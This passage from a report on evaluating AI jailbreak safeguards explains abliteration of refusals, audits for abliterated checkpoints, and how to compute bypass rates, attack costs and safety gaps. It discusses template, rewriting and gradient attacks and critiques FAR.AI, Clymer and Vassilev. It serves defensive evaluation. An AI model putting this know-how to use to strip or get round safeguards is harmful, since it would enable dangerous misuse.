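Damage can lead the evaluator to overestimate or underestimate risk. If the grader only checks for refusal phrases, it counts fluent nonsense as a successful attack. If the evaluator uses the copy to measure dangerous capability, the damage makes the original model look less dangerous than it is. In one of Young's 2026 experiments, a modified edit reduced Gemma 4's refusals by a further 19.9 points, but the resulting copy scored 53.0 points lower than the original on a coding test. A developer would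 have learned little about Gemma 4's hacking skills by testing that copy.

Most of Young's copies were in much better condition. Their average scores changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points, and at most 0.6% of any main copy's answers were empty or garbled. An answer that isn't a refusal may still not be harmful. In the four larger pairs, a separate classifier labeled only 75.1% of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful compliance. The evaluator should therefore count harmful answers directly instead of subtracting refusals from 100%.

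### Choosing a copy without favouring a tool

An automated search produces many edited copies of a model, and the rule for picking one can determine which tool looks stronger. Suppose tool A makes one copy that refuses 12% of harmful requests and barely differs from the original, and another that refuses 2% but differs a lot. Tool B's corresponding copies refuse 8% and 6%. B looks stronger if the rule allows only small changes (8% against 12%), but A looks stronger if the rule also allows large ones (2% against 6%).

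Young's rule had this kind of effect. It picked the copy with the fewest refusals among those whose edits had changed the start of the model's answers to harmless requests by no more than a set amount. That limit ruled out copies with fewer refusals than the one chosen in all eight optimisation-based runs on the larger pairs, but in only 15 of the 24 direction-based runs. When Young varied the limit and compared the refusal counts from the search, the kind of edit that had lost more effectiveness on the newer model switched in three of the four larger pairs.

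The limit was also a poor safeguard against damage, because the change in the start of the answers had almost no correlation with lost capability (−0.03). A measure based on whole answers correlated more strongly (−0.48).

The search used a crude grader that looked for stock refusal phrases near the start of each answer. Its counts matched the automated judge's on average, but for a typical edited model they were about 7 points too high or too low. The method that looked best during the search was also the best on new requests in only 7 of 12 comparisons. The evaluator should therefore fix the selection rule in advance, report results at more than one limit, and calculate the final rate from requests that the search did not use.

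### Side effects on other behaviour

Removing refusal can change how a model behaves on tasks it would never have refused. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had original and abliterated versions of a Gemma model and a Qwen model predict whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall over 18 weeks. Each model saw the same briefings for each decision, and the models made 21,600 decisions in total. The original models never refused.

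The abliterated models were more optimistic, predicting a rise more often than the originals by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Both also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise their own decisions. Stated confidence fell very slightly for Gemma and rose clearly for Qwen. Both abliterated models still followed the required answer format every time, so a basic check of instruction-following would not have revealed the change.

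This is a draft by a single researcher about one unusual task, and both edited models came from the same publisher, so other edits may have different effects. Still, if an abliterated agent takes more risks than the original in a test, the edit may be part of the reason. An evaluator can use the abliterated model to estimate what the original could do if it didn't refuse, but should be cautious about using it to predict how often the original would choose to do so.

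### Public copies of unknown origin

Many abliterated models are available to download, so evaluators don't have to make the edit themselves. But the publisher may have changed more than the refusal direction. Fafuła's abliterated copy of Gemma came with an outdated chat template (the file that turns messages into the text the model reads), which garbled the system prompt. Fafuła discarded the whole run and repeated it with the original model's template. In an earlier pilot, the original and the edited copy had been compressed with different tools, and repeated runs of the same decision disagreed in 45% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% in the clean experiment.

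Before using a public copy, the evaluator should compare its files with the original's, confirm that both models receive exactly the same text, and run both at the same numerical precision. If the publisher won't explain how they made the copy, the evaluator can't attribute its behaviour to abliteration alone.

Conversely, an evaluator may need to check whether an unlabelled copy has had its refusal removed. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes an audit that combines two comparisons between the copy and a trusted reference model: how differently each processes harmful and harmless requests, and how their weights differ. The test set contained 273 checkpoints, including harmless fine-tunes that the audit might confuse with abliterated ones. Given one abliterated and one other checkpoint, the audit scored the abliterated one higher about 95% of the time. On model families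 it had not seen, its balanced accuracy was 89%, which would mean about 22 mistakes among 100 abliterated and 100 other checkpoints.

The audit can help sort large numbers of checkpoints, but it can't certify one as safe. It fails if the reference is false, and an owner with full access to the weights can train a model to pass. It also checks for a particular kind of alteration, so the evaluator still has to send the model harmful requests and grade its answers.

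### Controls

The most basic control is the original model, tested with the same requests, settings and grader. The second is a random edit that changes the weights by the same total amount as abliteration, but along directions unrelated to refusal. It shows whether the result came from removing refusal or would follow from any edit of that size. The evaluator should also measure general capability before and after each edit. The figures below are invented.

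| Copy | Refuses harmful requests | General knowledge test | Dangerous biology test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90% | 70% | 9% |
| Random edit of equal size | 87% | 69% | 11% |
| Abliterated | 6% | 66% | 50% |

Refusal fell by 84 points after abliteration and by 3 after the random edit, so removing the refusal direction explains nearly all of the drop. The original model scored 9% on the biology test mostly because it refused to answer. Abliteration also lowered the general score by 4 points, compared with 1 for the random edit. This suggests that abliteration did some damage, and that an undamaged model that didn't refuse might score above 50% in biology.

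If the random edit had lowered refusal to 30%, the conclusion would instead be that the model's refusals are so fragile that almost any change to the weights could break them, including changes customers make for harmless reasons. One random edit can be unusually mild or destructive, so the evaluator should make several and report the range.

The same control would help explain the optimism that Fafuła measured, because the experiment compared only original models and their abliterated copies. If random edits also made the models more optimistic, the cause would be disturbance to the weights in general, and the loss of refusal would have little to do with it.

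### The safety gap

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* calls accuracy multiplied by compliance a model's effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is how far this figure rises when the evaluator removes the safeguards:

> safety gap = (accuracy × compliance) after removal − (accuracy × compliance) before removal

Suppose a small model answers 40% of the questions correctly and a large one answers 80%. Suppose also that abliteration raises compliance from 50% to 95% for the small model and from 20% to 95% for the large one, without changing accuracy. The small model's effective dangerous capability would rise from 20% to 38%, a gap of 18 points. The large model would look slightly safer before abliteration, but its effective dangerous capability would rise from 16% to 76%, a gap of 60 points.

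FAR.AI's Llama 3 results follow this pattern, and the gap widened with model size. The altered models mostly complied, whether FAR.AI had fine-tuned them or suppressed refusal inside them. But the main comparison used fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how wide the gap would be with abliteration alone. The Qwen2.5-Coder results suggest that size also matters after abliteration, since the smallest model was by far the least able to do the harmful task.

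Effective dangerous capability multiplies a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by its compliance on open-ended versions of the questions that a safety classifier had flagged as dangerous. A model may recognise the right option without being able to explain it, so the product could overstate how much help an attacker would get. Guessing can also inflate the result. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing can get 25% right, and if it complies with every request, its effective dangerous capability is also 25%.

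A small safety gap doesn't mean a model is safe. A highly capable model that never refused anything would have a gap of zero, because removing its safeguards would change nothing. Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights should therefore look first at the figure for the model with its safeguards removed, since attackers will use that version.

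## Calculating the worst-case bypass rate and the attack cost

All of these tests produce a grid of results, with a row for each request, a column for each attack, and a mark wherever the attack got a harmful answer. An evaluator can calculate several bypass rates from the same grid, and the rates can differ widely. In this toy example, the evaluator tries three attacks on ten requests.

| Attack | Requests it works on | Bypass rate |
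| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% |
| C | 7 | 10% |

### Average, best and combined rates

The average bypass rate gives every attempt equal weight. Nine of the 30 attempts worked, so the average is 30%. This is the chance of success for an attacker who picks a jailbreak from the list at random and uses it once. Adding weak attacks to the test lowers the average, even though the safeguards stay the same. For example, adding seven attacks that fail in all 70 of their attempts would lower it to 9 in 100, or 9%.

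The best single attack has a bypass rate of 40%. This is the rate for an attacker who has found or bought the strongest jailbreak on the list and reuses it on every request. A threshold for universal jailbreaks applies to this rate.

For the combined rate, a request counts as answered if any attack gets an answer. Requests 1 to 7 qualify, so the combined rate is 70%. This is the rate for an attacker who tries every attack on every request and can recognise a good answer.

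> average rate = successful attempts ÷ (requests × attacks)
>
> best single attack = most requests answered by any one attack ÷ requests
>
> combined rate = requests answered by at least one attack ÷ requests

"Worst-case bypass rate" can mean either the best single rate or the combined rate, so the evaluator should report both and label them. The gap can be large. With SEAM, one well-chosen edit worked on 58% of requests and the full set worked on 73%. In the toy case, a developer could truthfully report that no single jailbreak worked on even half of the ten requests, although an attacker who tried every jailbreak would get answers to seven.

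A fix can also affect the two rates differently. If the developer blocks attack A, the best single rate stays at 40% because attack B still works, but the combined rate falls from 70% to 50%.

Grading errors affect the combined rate most, because one false alarm is enough to count a request as answered. FAR.AI's graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of answers that were not jailbroken. If those errors were independent, a request that the safeguards blocked every time would have a 7% chance of at least one false alarm after three attacks and a 90% chance after 100. Before reporting a combined rate, the evaluator should have a person check at least one answer graded as successful for each request.

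### Success within k tries

Attackers often have time to try several attacks but not all of them. Suppose an attacker in the toy case picks *k* different attacks at random for each request. When *k* = 1, the expected success rate is 30%. When *k* = 2, it is 53%, the average over the possible pairs of attacks, which succeed on six, five and five requests. When *k* = 3, it is 70%.

Repeating the same attack can also help, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If each try on a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

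> success within k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The evaluator has to calculate the chance that at least one of several tries succeeds for each request, and then average the results. Suppose the average bypass rate is 10% per try. If every request has a 10% chance per try, ten tries at each will succeed on about 65% of requests. If one request in ten always gets an answer and the other nine never do, ten tries at each will still succeed on only 10%.

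When the evaluator has recorded *n* tries on a request, of which *c* succeeded, a better estimate for *k* tries is:

> success within k tries = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* tries drawn from the record are all failures. With 5 successes in 50 tries, the estimate for ten tries is 69%.

Neither formula works for attackers who learn from each reply. Jain and colleagues' attackers almost never succeeded in the first round, so extrapolating from it would have predicted almost no success after 15 rounds. To measure an adaptive attacker, the evaluator has to run complete searches of *k* rounds and count how many succeed.

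Two published bypass rates are comparable only if they are measured over the same number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, reports the chance of a break in one attempt for chemical and biological misuse. The chemical figure for Google's Gemini 4 Neon is 5.7%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker counts prompt-injection breaks within 15 attacks, with rates from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the chemical attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed on every request, a 5.7% chance in one attempt would become 59% within 15.

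### How uncertain the rates are

Ten requests are too few for a precise rate. A common way to express the uncertainty is a 95% Wilson interval, which Timm and colleagues also use. For a measured rate *p* from *n* independent trials, with *z* = 1.96, it runs between:

> (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Attack A worked on 4 of 10 requests, which gives an interval of 17% to 69%. If it had worked on 40 of 100, the interval would be 31% to 50%. A jailbreak that works on 54 of 72 requests just meets FAR.AI's threshold, but its interval is 64% to 84%, so its true rate could easily be below 75%.

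These intervals account only for chance in which requests were sampled, not for grading errors. They are too narrow if requests on the same subject tend to succeed or fail together. They also don't correct for picking the best of many attacks, so the evaluator should retest that attack on new requests, as with the worst configuration.

Intervals can also show whether a difference between two models is likely due to chance. For FAR.AI's random search, the intervals are about 5.0% to 8.0% on Grok 4.5 and 1.1% to 2.8% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the number of universal jailbreaks in this pool is almost certainly higher for Grok 4.5.

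### What no successes can show

When nothing works, the simplest interval, the measured rate plus or minus a margin, shrinks to exactly zero. Statisticians use the rule of three instead. If a share *p* of a pool of attacks works, the chance that *n* random draws all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives:

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With *n* = 1,000, this gives the 0.3% bound already mentioned for random search on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The same rule applies to requests, so a jailbreak that fails on all 200 pathogen requests in the earlier worked claim might still work on up to about 1.5% of similar requests.

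The 0.3% bound applies only to FAR.AI's pool of combinations. An adaptive attacker writes prompts outside that pool, so the bound doesn't limit the attacker's chance of success.

The evaluator also can't treat 1,000 combinations as 1,000 separate ideas, because FAR.AI built all of them around 23 ways of framing the request. The test therefore provides at most 23 failures for estimating how often a new framing would work. Even if those 23 framings were a random sample of all possible framings, which they aren't, up to 12% of framings could still work.

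### Cost in computation

Two models with the same bypass rate may take very different amounts of effort to break. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures that effort in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer does. One TFLOP is a trillion of them. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 3.5 TFLOPs to process 250 tokens.

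The researchers allow an attack up to ten tries per request and stop when one succeeds. They then draw a risk-compute curve, where each point represents a limit on the number of tries. The horizontal axis shows the average computation spent per request, and the vertical axis shows the share of requests answered. The computation needed for 50% success is the horizontal value of the first point at which at least half of the requests are answered.

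For example, suppose each try uses 10 TFLOPs, and an attack gets answers to 30 of 100 requests on the first try and another 25 on the second. After one try, the attack has used an average of 10 TFLOPs per request and succeeded on 30%. Only the 70 unanswered requests need a second try, so the average rises to 17 TFLOPs and success to 55%. The computation to 50% is therefore 17 TFLOPs, averaged over all requests, including failures. The attack used about 31 TFLOPs per success (17 ÷ 0.55).

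The team tested three kinds of attack on ten small open-weight models. The template attack puts the request into ready-made prompts that disguise it. In the rewriting attack, another model revises the prompt after each failure. The gradient attack uses the target's weights to test more than a hundred small changes at every step. The table compares the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

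| Attack | Success within ten tries, 0.5B | Success within ten tries, 7B | TFLOPs to 50%, 0.5B | TFLOPs to 50%, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Template | 99% | 94% | 8.2 | 22.8 |
| Rewriting | 99% | 97% | 15.5 | 38.9 |
| Gradient | 99% | 73% | 20.0 | 399.7 |

Template attacks succeed about equally often on both models but take 2.8 times as much computation on the larger one, while gradient attacks take 20 times as much. A developer who tested only with gradient attacks might conclude that size protects the model, even though an attacker could use a template for about a seventeenth of the computation.

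Much of the increase comes from the extra computation each attack step takes on a larger model. The 7B model has about 15 times as many parameters, so the same number of steps would take up to 15 times as much computation. The drop in success from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model resists gradient attacks.

The absolute figures also need checking. Ehghaghi and colleagues say their totals include the grader, a model with 8 billion parameters that reads about 2,000 tokens per answer. By their formula, grading one answer would take about 32 TFLOPs, but they report only 8.2 TFLOPs for the whole template attack on the smallest model. Until someone explains the difference, evaluators shouldn't convert these totals into dollars.

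The curves still show patterns that a single success rate could miss. The developers of Tulu 3 released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Gradient and rewriting attacks never reached 50% success against the copy trained on example answers. Against the copy with two more stages of training, gradient attacks reached 50% at 503.6 TFLOPs and rewriting attacks at 72.4 TFLOPs. Rewriting attacks needed 44.8 TFLOPs to reach 50% on a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, up from 31.3 on the ordinary version. But gradient attacks, which never reached 50% on the ordinary version, did so on the safety-trained one at 189.0 TFLOPs. The computation that template attacks needed on the safety-trained version also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with cybercrime requiring much less than harassment.

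A 50% threshold can exaggerate small differences. The template attack reached exactly 50% on the first trained copy of Tulu 3, at 52.4 TFLOPs. If it had succeeded slightly less often, the computation needed to reach the threshold would have been counted as infinite. The researchers therefore add a second measure, average efficiency, which they report as risk per TFLOP. But their formula divides the area under the curve by total computation, which gives an average success rate, so anyone who reuses the measure should check the units first.

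### FAR.AI's two dollar figures

Timm and colleagues estimate attack cost in dollars in two ways. The simpler way is to divide the money FAR.AI spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, counting a jailbreak once even if it works in several domains. The average cost per jailbreak is about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The other is a modelled cost for an attacker who wants one universal jailbreak in a particular domain and stops after finding it.

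| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

The two figures can differ widely. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, where the modelled cost is $206. It also claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. The technical report contradicts this, because the $58 is an average over jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

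The modelled cost multiplies four quantities:

> cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor

A candidate is one combination of jailbreak techniques. Timm and colleagues describe five factors, two of which determine the number of attempts per candidate.

The **price per attempt** is the average API fee for sending one disguised request and receiving the reply. If the developer halves its prices, the estimated attack cost also halves, even though the safeguards are no weaker.

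The model estimates how many candidates an attacker must try per success by dividing the number of candidates by the number of successes, so 20 successes among 1,000 candidates means trying 50 on average. Each candidate counts as a fraction of a success equal to its estimated chance of passing both a short screening test and a longer confirmation test. The calculation also marks down candidates that work on less than 90% of requests. One that works on exactly 75% counts as about a third of a success, which helps explain why the modelled costs exceed the average spend.

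The redundancy factor in Timm and colleagues' cost model overstates the cost for the attacker they describe, who tries candidates in random order. The factor raises the cost when the working jailbreaks are minor variations on one idea, because Timm and colleagues argue that one cluster is harder to find than the same number of scattered successes. But for this attacker, only the number of successes matters. If 10 of 1,000 candidates work, the first success takes about 91 tries on average, whether or not the ten resemble each other. The factor would make more sense as a measure of how easily one repair could block all ten.

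A jailbreak that works once may not work reliably, so the modelled attacker tests each promising candidate 103 times to reach the confidence they want.

**How well the attacker screens.** The attacker screens each candidate on eight requests, as FAR.AI did in its first stage. If a share *s* of candidates passes, then:

> attempts per candidate = 8 + s × (103 − 8)

Suppose an attempt costs $0.02, 10% of candidates pass the screen, the attacker tries 50 candidates, and the redundancy factor is 1.5. Each candidate then takes 17.5 attempts on average, and the search costs about $26, compared with about $155 without the screen. In FAR.AI's estimates, dropping the screen raises Grok 4.5's median cost across the five domains from $164 to $925. Changing the settings changes the dollar amounts a lot but not the order of the models.

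### Where the 103 tests come from

The modelled attacker wants to distinguish a jailbreak that works 75% of the time from one that works 85%. The attacker accepts a 5% chance of approving the weaker one and wants an 80% chance of approving the stronger one.

With *n* tests, the measured rate varies around the true rate *p* with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). That is 0.433/√n for a true rate of 75% and 0.357/√n for 85%. To meet the 5% limit, the pass mark has to be 1.645 standard deviations above 75%. To give the stronger jailbreak an 80% chance, it also has to be 0.842 standard deviations below 85%. Both conditions hold when:

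> 0.75 + 1.645 × 0.433/√n = 0.85 − 0.842 × 0.357/√n
>
> √n = (1.645 × 0.433 + 0.842 × 0.357) ÷ 0.10 ≈ 10.13
>
> n ≈ 102.6, rounded up to 103

Halving the ten-point gap to five points would raise the number of tests to 441.

The pass mark that fits this calculation is about 82%, or 85 successes out of 103. But when Timm and colleagues calculate each candidate's chance of passing, they require only 78 successes, which is 75% of 103, rounded up. A jailbreak with a true rate of 75% would reach 78 almost half the time, so the 5% limit on false approvals does not hold. Marking down weaker candidates reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. FAR.AI's own full test had only 72 requests per domain, fewer than the 103 its attacker would need.

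### The bound of $14,200

Twelve of the 20 cells in the cost table show the same bound. With no successes, the formula would divide by zero, so Timm and colleagues use the rule of three and divide by about three instead. For 1,000 candidates, this gives about 334 candidates per jailbreak. The other quantities in the formula still depend on the model and the domain. The four models have different prices, so their bounds should differ. Timm and colleagues don't explain why they are the same.

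The bound is also the same for an attacker who skips the screening test. Skipping it should cost up to 13 times as much in a domain where no attack works, because most candidates there should fail the screen after eight attempts. The bounds most likely match because FAR.AI used one price for every model and assumed that nearly every candidate would get the full 103 attempts. In that case, $14,200 corresponds to about $0.41 per attempt.

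Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 cost much less than that. FAR.AI's random search produced 63 jailbreaks at $58 each, or about $3,650 in total. The search included at least 40,000 attempts, so each attempt cost at most about $0.09 on average. At that price, and with no redundancy factor, the bound for biology on Grok 4.5 would be about $3,100 without screening, or as little as $240 if every candidate failed the screen. The published bound is therefore probably far too high.

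The rule of three gives an upper bound on how common working jailbreaks are, and therefore a lower bound on the average cost of finding one. Timm and colleagues also describe this cost bound as the least an attacker would have to spend, at 95% confidence, but a lucky attacker could find a jailbreak on the first try. Even if the average cost were exactly $14,200, about 63% of attackers would succeed before spending that much.

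Models that share this lower bound cannot be ranked by cost. One might cost $15,000 to break and another $15 million, and both would appear as ">$14,200". A longer search that still found nothing would raise the bound even if the safeguards had not changed. FAR.AI's claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold relies on this bound, so it is less certain than the finding that two models had many universal jailbreaks and two had none in the same test.

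### Comparing the cost with the attacker's budget

An average cost doesn't directly answer a claim about attackers with a fixed budget. For a random search with average cost *M*, the chance of success within a budget *B* is approximately:

> chance of success within budget = 1 − e^(−B/M)

The developer in the earlier worked claim wants fewer than 10% of attackers with $2,000 to succeed. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's modelled cyber cost of $581, about 97% would succeed. At an average cost of $14,200, FAR.AI's highest published bound, about 13% would, so a model that reaches that bound could still fail the claim. The true share would probably be higher, because the claim counts a jailbreak that works on half the requests, while FAR.AI requires 75%.

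The average cost per jailbreak has to include the cost of failed searches. Suppose an evaluator runs ten searches and stops each one at $500. Four succeed at an average cost of $200, and the other six reach the limit without succeeding. Dividing the total of $3,800 by the four successes gives $950 per jailbreak, which is a better estimate than $200 if the chance of success stays the same as a search continues. Some searches might never succeed, however long they run, so the evaluator should also report that six of the ten failed.

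### What each unit of cost leaves out

| Unit | Best use | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dollars | Comparing an attack with a budget | Usually skilled labour and tool building; changes with API prices |
| Computation | Comparing automated attacks on open-weight models | Human ideas, hardware limits and the price a hosted service charges |
| Queries | Estimating how much of the attack a developer could notice or limit | The size of each query, and any work done on the attacker's own machines |
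| Expert hours | Measuring attacks that need human judgement | The testers' skill, and the tools and earlier attacks they start with |

Converting queries into dollars can hide the most important obstacle to an attack. The UK AI Security Institute reports an automated search that cost about $330 but needed 660,000 queries. The search raised the average score on harmful questions to 25.5%, or 39.9% with the best of 50 tries. A developer that watches for repeated blocked requests could make such an attack much harder without changing the price per query.

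Query counts can also be misleadingly low. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed gradient attacks on a small open-weight model and used them against a larger one, which stood in for a hosted service. The attacks succeeded on only 15% of requests, but finding them required no queries to the larger model, so its developer would have had nothing to detect during that stage.

FAR.AI's dollar figures assume that the attacker already has its tools. Building a similar set would add to the first attacker's cost, but an expert who had one would need far fewer tries on a weak model than random search does. The announcement also states that the figures are not market prices. A more complete estimate would be:

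> total cost = tool building + (queries × price per query) + (accounts lost × cost per account) + (search hours × hourly rate)

Suppose an attacker spends 40 hours building tools, at $100 an hour, and then runs an automated search that sends 5,000 queries at $0.05 each. The developer bans each account after 100 queries, and each account costs $20. The tools cost $4,000, the 50 accounts $1,000 and the queries $250, for a total of $5,250. The API fees that FAR.AI measures would be less than 5% of that.

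If the attacker shares the jailbreak with 1,000 people, the search has cost $5.25 per user. The evaluator should therefore measure the cost of using a jailbreak separately from the cost of finding it, for instance by asking someone with no jailbreaking experience to apply it to new requests. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction in its draft rating system for cyber jailbreaks, which scores ease of discovery and ease of deployment separately, each from zero to three.

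## Deciding whether the safeguard is good enough

A jailbreak that costs $5,000 to find may deter a student acting alone but not a criminal group. To judge whether the safeguard is good enough, the developer has to estimate how many attackers would pay that much and what harm they could then do, and decide how much added harm is too much. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* reduces the problem to choosing what to measure and what threshold to set for a given level of risk.

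### From effort to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues show one way to make these choices by writing an example safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In their example, a hypothetical developer hosts an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm.

Each red-teamer's work produces a curve relating the time spent evading safeguards to the number of harmful requests fulfilled. The developer adds time for account bans, combines the curves, and feeds the result into an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. Experts supply the other inputs: how many people attempt the attack each year, how long they are willing to work on it, how likely they are to succeed, and how much damage a success would do.

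The model treats safeguards purely as a delay. A novice sends the same requests as they would to an unprotected assistant, in the same order, but takes longer:

> time needed with safeguards = time needed without safeguards + time spent evading them

The longer an attack takes, the more people give up. The expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the average chance of success, times the damage per success. Subtracting the harm expected if nobody had the assistant gives the assistant's contribution. (The paper's printed formula for the case without an assistant uses the success rate with one. This looks like a misprint, and anyone reusing the formula should correct it.)

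In an invented example, ten novices a year attempt an attack, and 1% of those who finish the work succeed. The work takes 200 days alone, or 60 days and 120 requests with an unprotected assistant. Testers need half a day per request to evade the safeguards, which adds 60 days.

| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes a year | Added by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
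| No assistant | 200 | 2% | 0.002 | |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 30% | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 120 | 9% | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Someone posts a jailbreak that cuts evasion to 6 days | 66 | 27% | 0.027 | 0.025 |

If the developer decided beforehand to tolerate at most 0.01 added successes a year, it could release the assistant with its safeguards. The posted jailbreak would raise the estimate above that threshold, and the developer would have to act.

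### Acting on the threshold

The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe follows three policies. It doesn't release a model whose estimated risk is above the threshold. After release, it keeps paying testers to look for jailbreaks, for months if necessary. If it estimates that risk will exceed the threshold, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues admit the month is arbitrary. To check whether it is short enough, they simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to reach the threshold, because novices needed a long time to complete an attack. But some attackers, particularly in cybersecurity, could do serious damage within a day of getting an answer, and a month would then be far too long. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats to future work. Their method is also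 hard to apply when a few requests can cause harm, since a delay of half a day per request adds little to an attack that needs only three requests.

### How far to trust the estimate

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and say that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that developers can make every assumption conservative, though too much caution would cause false alarms. In their invented example, doubling the attempts from 10 to 20 a year would raise the added risk from 0.007 to 0.014, above the threshold, with the same safeguards. The model holds the number of attempts fixed, so it leaves out people who would try only because the assistant makes the attack look feasible.

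The safety case also assumes that paid testers can stand in for real attackers. It requires testers to be more competent on average than individual novices and to earn large sums for success. That assumption is reasonable for a novice working alone, but much weaker for a public product, where one unusually good user can find a jailbreak and share it. Suppose one in a thousand skilled users could find a universal jailbreak. There is a 97% chance that 29 testers would all fail, but if 5,000 such users tried, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one would succeed. Continued testing and rewards for reported jailbreaks reduce this problem, but a release decision based on 29 failed testers does not account for it.

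Paid testers may also give up sooner than a committed attacker, because they stop when the fee no longer justifies the hours. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, also suspect that some capable jailbreakers already avoid reward programmes because the programmes require confidentiality agreements, though their evidence is mostly online comments. If real attackers needed only 20 days to evade the safeguards in the example, instead of the testers' 60, about 20% of novices would persist and the added risk would be 0.018. A developer should try such variations before relying on an estimate that only just passes.

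### Making attacks too expensive

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that some prompt will always get past an AI system's safeguards. According to NIST, he wants developers to reach the point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers’ resources". His approach combines constant red-teaming, continual updates, and preparation to limit the damage from successful attacks and recover quickly. Similarly, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers perfect resistance impossible at present and tries to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive.

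In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) supports his position with a proof that adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev models the safeguards as a checker that accepts only statements whose proofs it can verify.

The statement in his proof is that no program of *n* bits or fewer can print a particular prompt that the policy already blocks. This is true of some blocked prompts, because there are infinitely many of them and only finitely many programs that short. If the checker could confirm the statement for one of these prompts, a short program could search through every prompt and every proof until it found such a prompt, then print it. For large *n*, this program would be shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts the statement. The checker therefore can't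 confirm the statement for any prompt.

This is a limit on what a checker can prove about how far a prompt can be compressed. A filter can block a harmful request without such a proof. Vassilev concludes from the unprovable statement that some prompts "will evade any policy", but this doesn't follow. Blocking every message, for example, is a simple, finite rule that no prompt can evade. To prove the conclusion, Vassilev would at least have to assume that the filter lets harmless requests through. Vassilev also covers prompts of limited length, but there are finitely many of these, so a complete list of the harmful ones could exist in principle, although it would be impractically long.

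The proof also doesn't show how hard it is to find a bypass, and Vassilev notes that it gives attackers no method for doing so. Practical experience is a better argument for his position. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system covered by its trends report, and adaptive attacks got past all 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. A developer can reasonably assume that a bypass exists and concentrate on how hard it is to find.

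### The cheapest way in

Attackers can undermine this aim by choosing the cheapest target. If three equally useful models cost $50,000, $20,000 and $300 to jailbreak, an attacker pays $300, and doubling the cost of jailbreaking the first model doesn't change that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the industry's safeguards as an inconsistent patchwork. Sharing jailbreaks lowers the cost further, since only one person has to find each one. Vassilev himself says that after hackers find a vulnerability in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it in another system with the same weakness.

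This objection is strongest when the weakly protected model is as capable as the others. If the $300 model can't do the dangerous task, the attacker still has to break one of the expensive ones.

Defenders of the cost approach can reply that a jailbreak for a hosted model works only through the developer's servers. Everyone who uses a shared jailbreak risks revealing it, and the developer can ban their accounts and fix the weakness. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues updates its model and filters every 24 hours with newly discovered jailbreaks. In the invented example, the attack takes 66 days even with the posted jailbreak, so novices lose most of the benefit if the developer blocks the jailbreak after three days.

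Fast patching is an adequate defence only if the fixes also stop variations of the attack. AISI found new universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol after each round of repairs, so fast patching may delay experts by only hours. Every developer of a sufficiently capable model would also have to patch quickly.

None of this works for open weights, because the developer can't monitor or patch downloaded copies or ban the people who use them. One person can remove the refusals cheaply, as with Kimi K2.5, and share the altered copy, so later users spend almost no time on evasion. The decision to publish weights therefore has to depend on what the model can do without safeguards, or on an argument that society can withstand the misuse. AISI's example is hardening critical infrastructure against cyber attacks.

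### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

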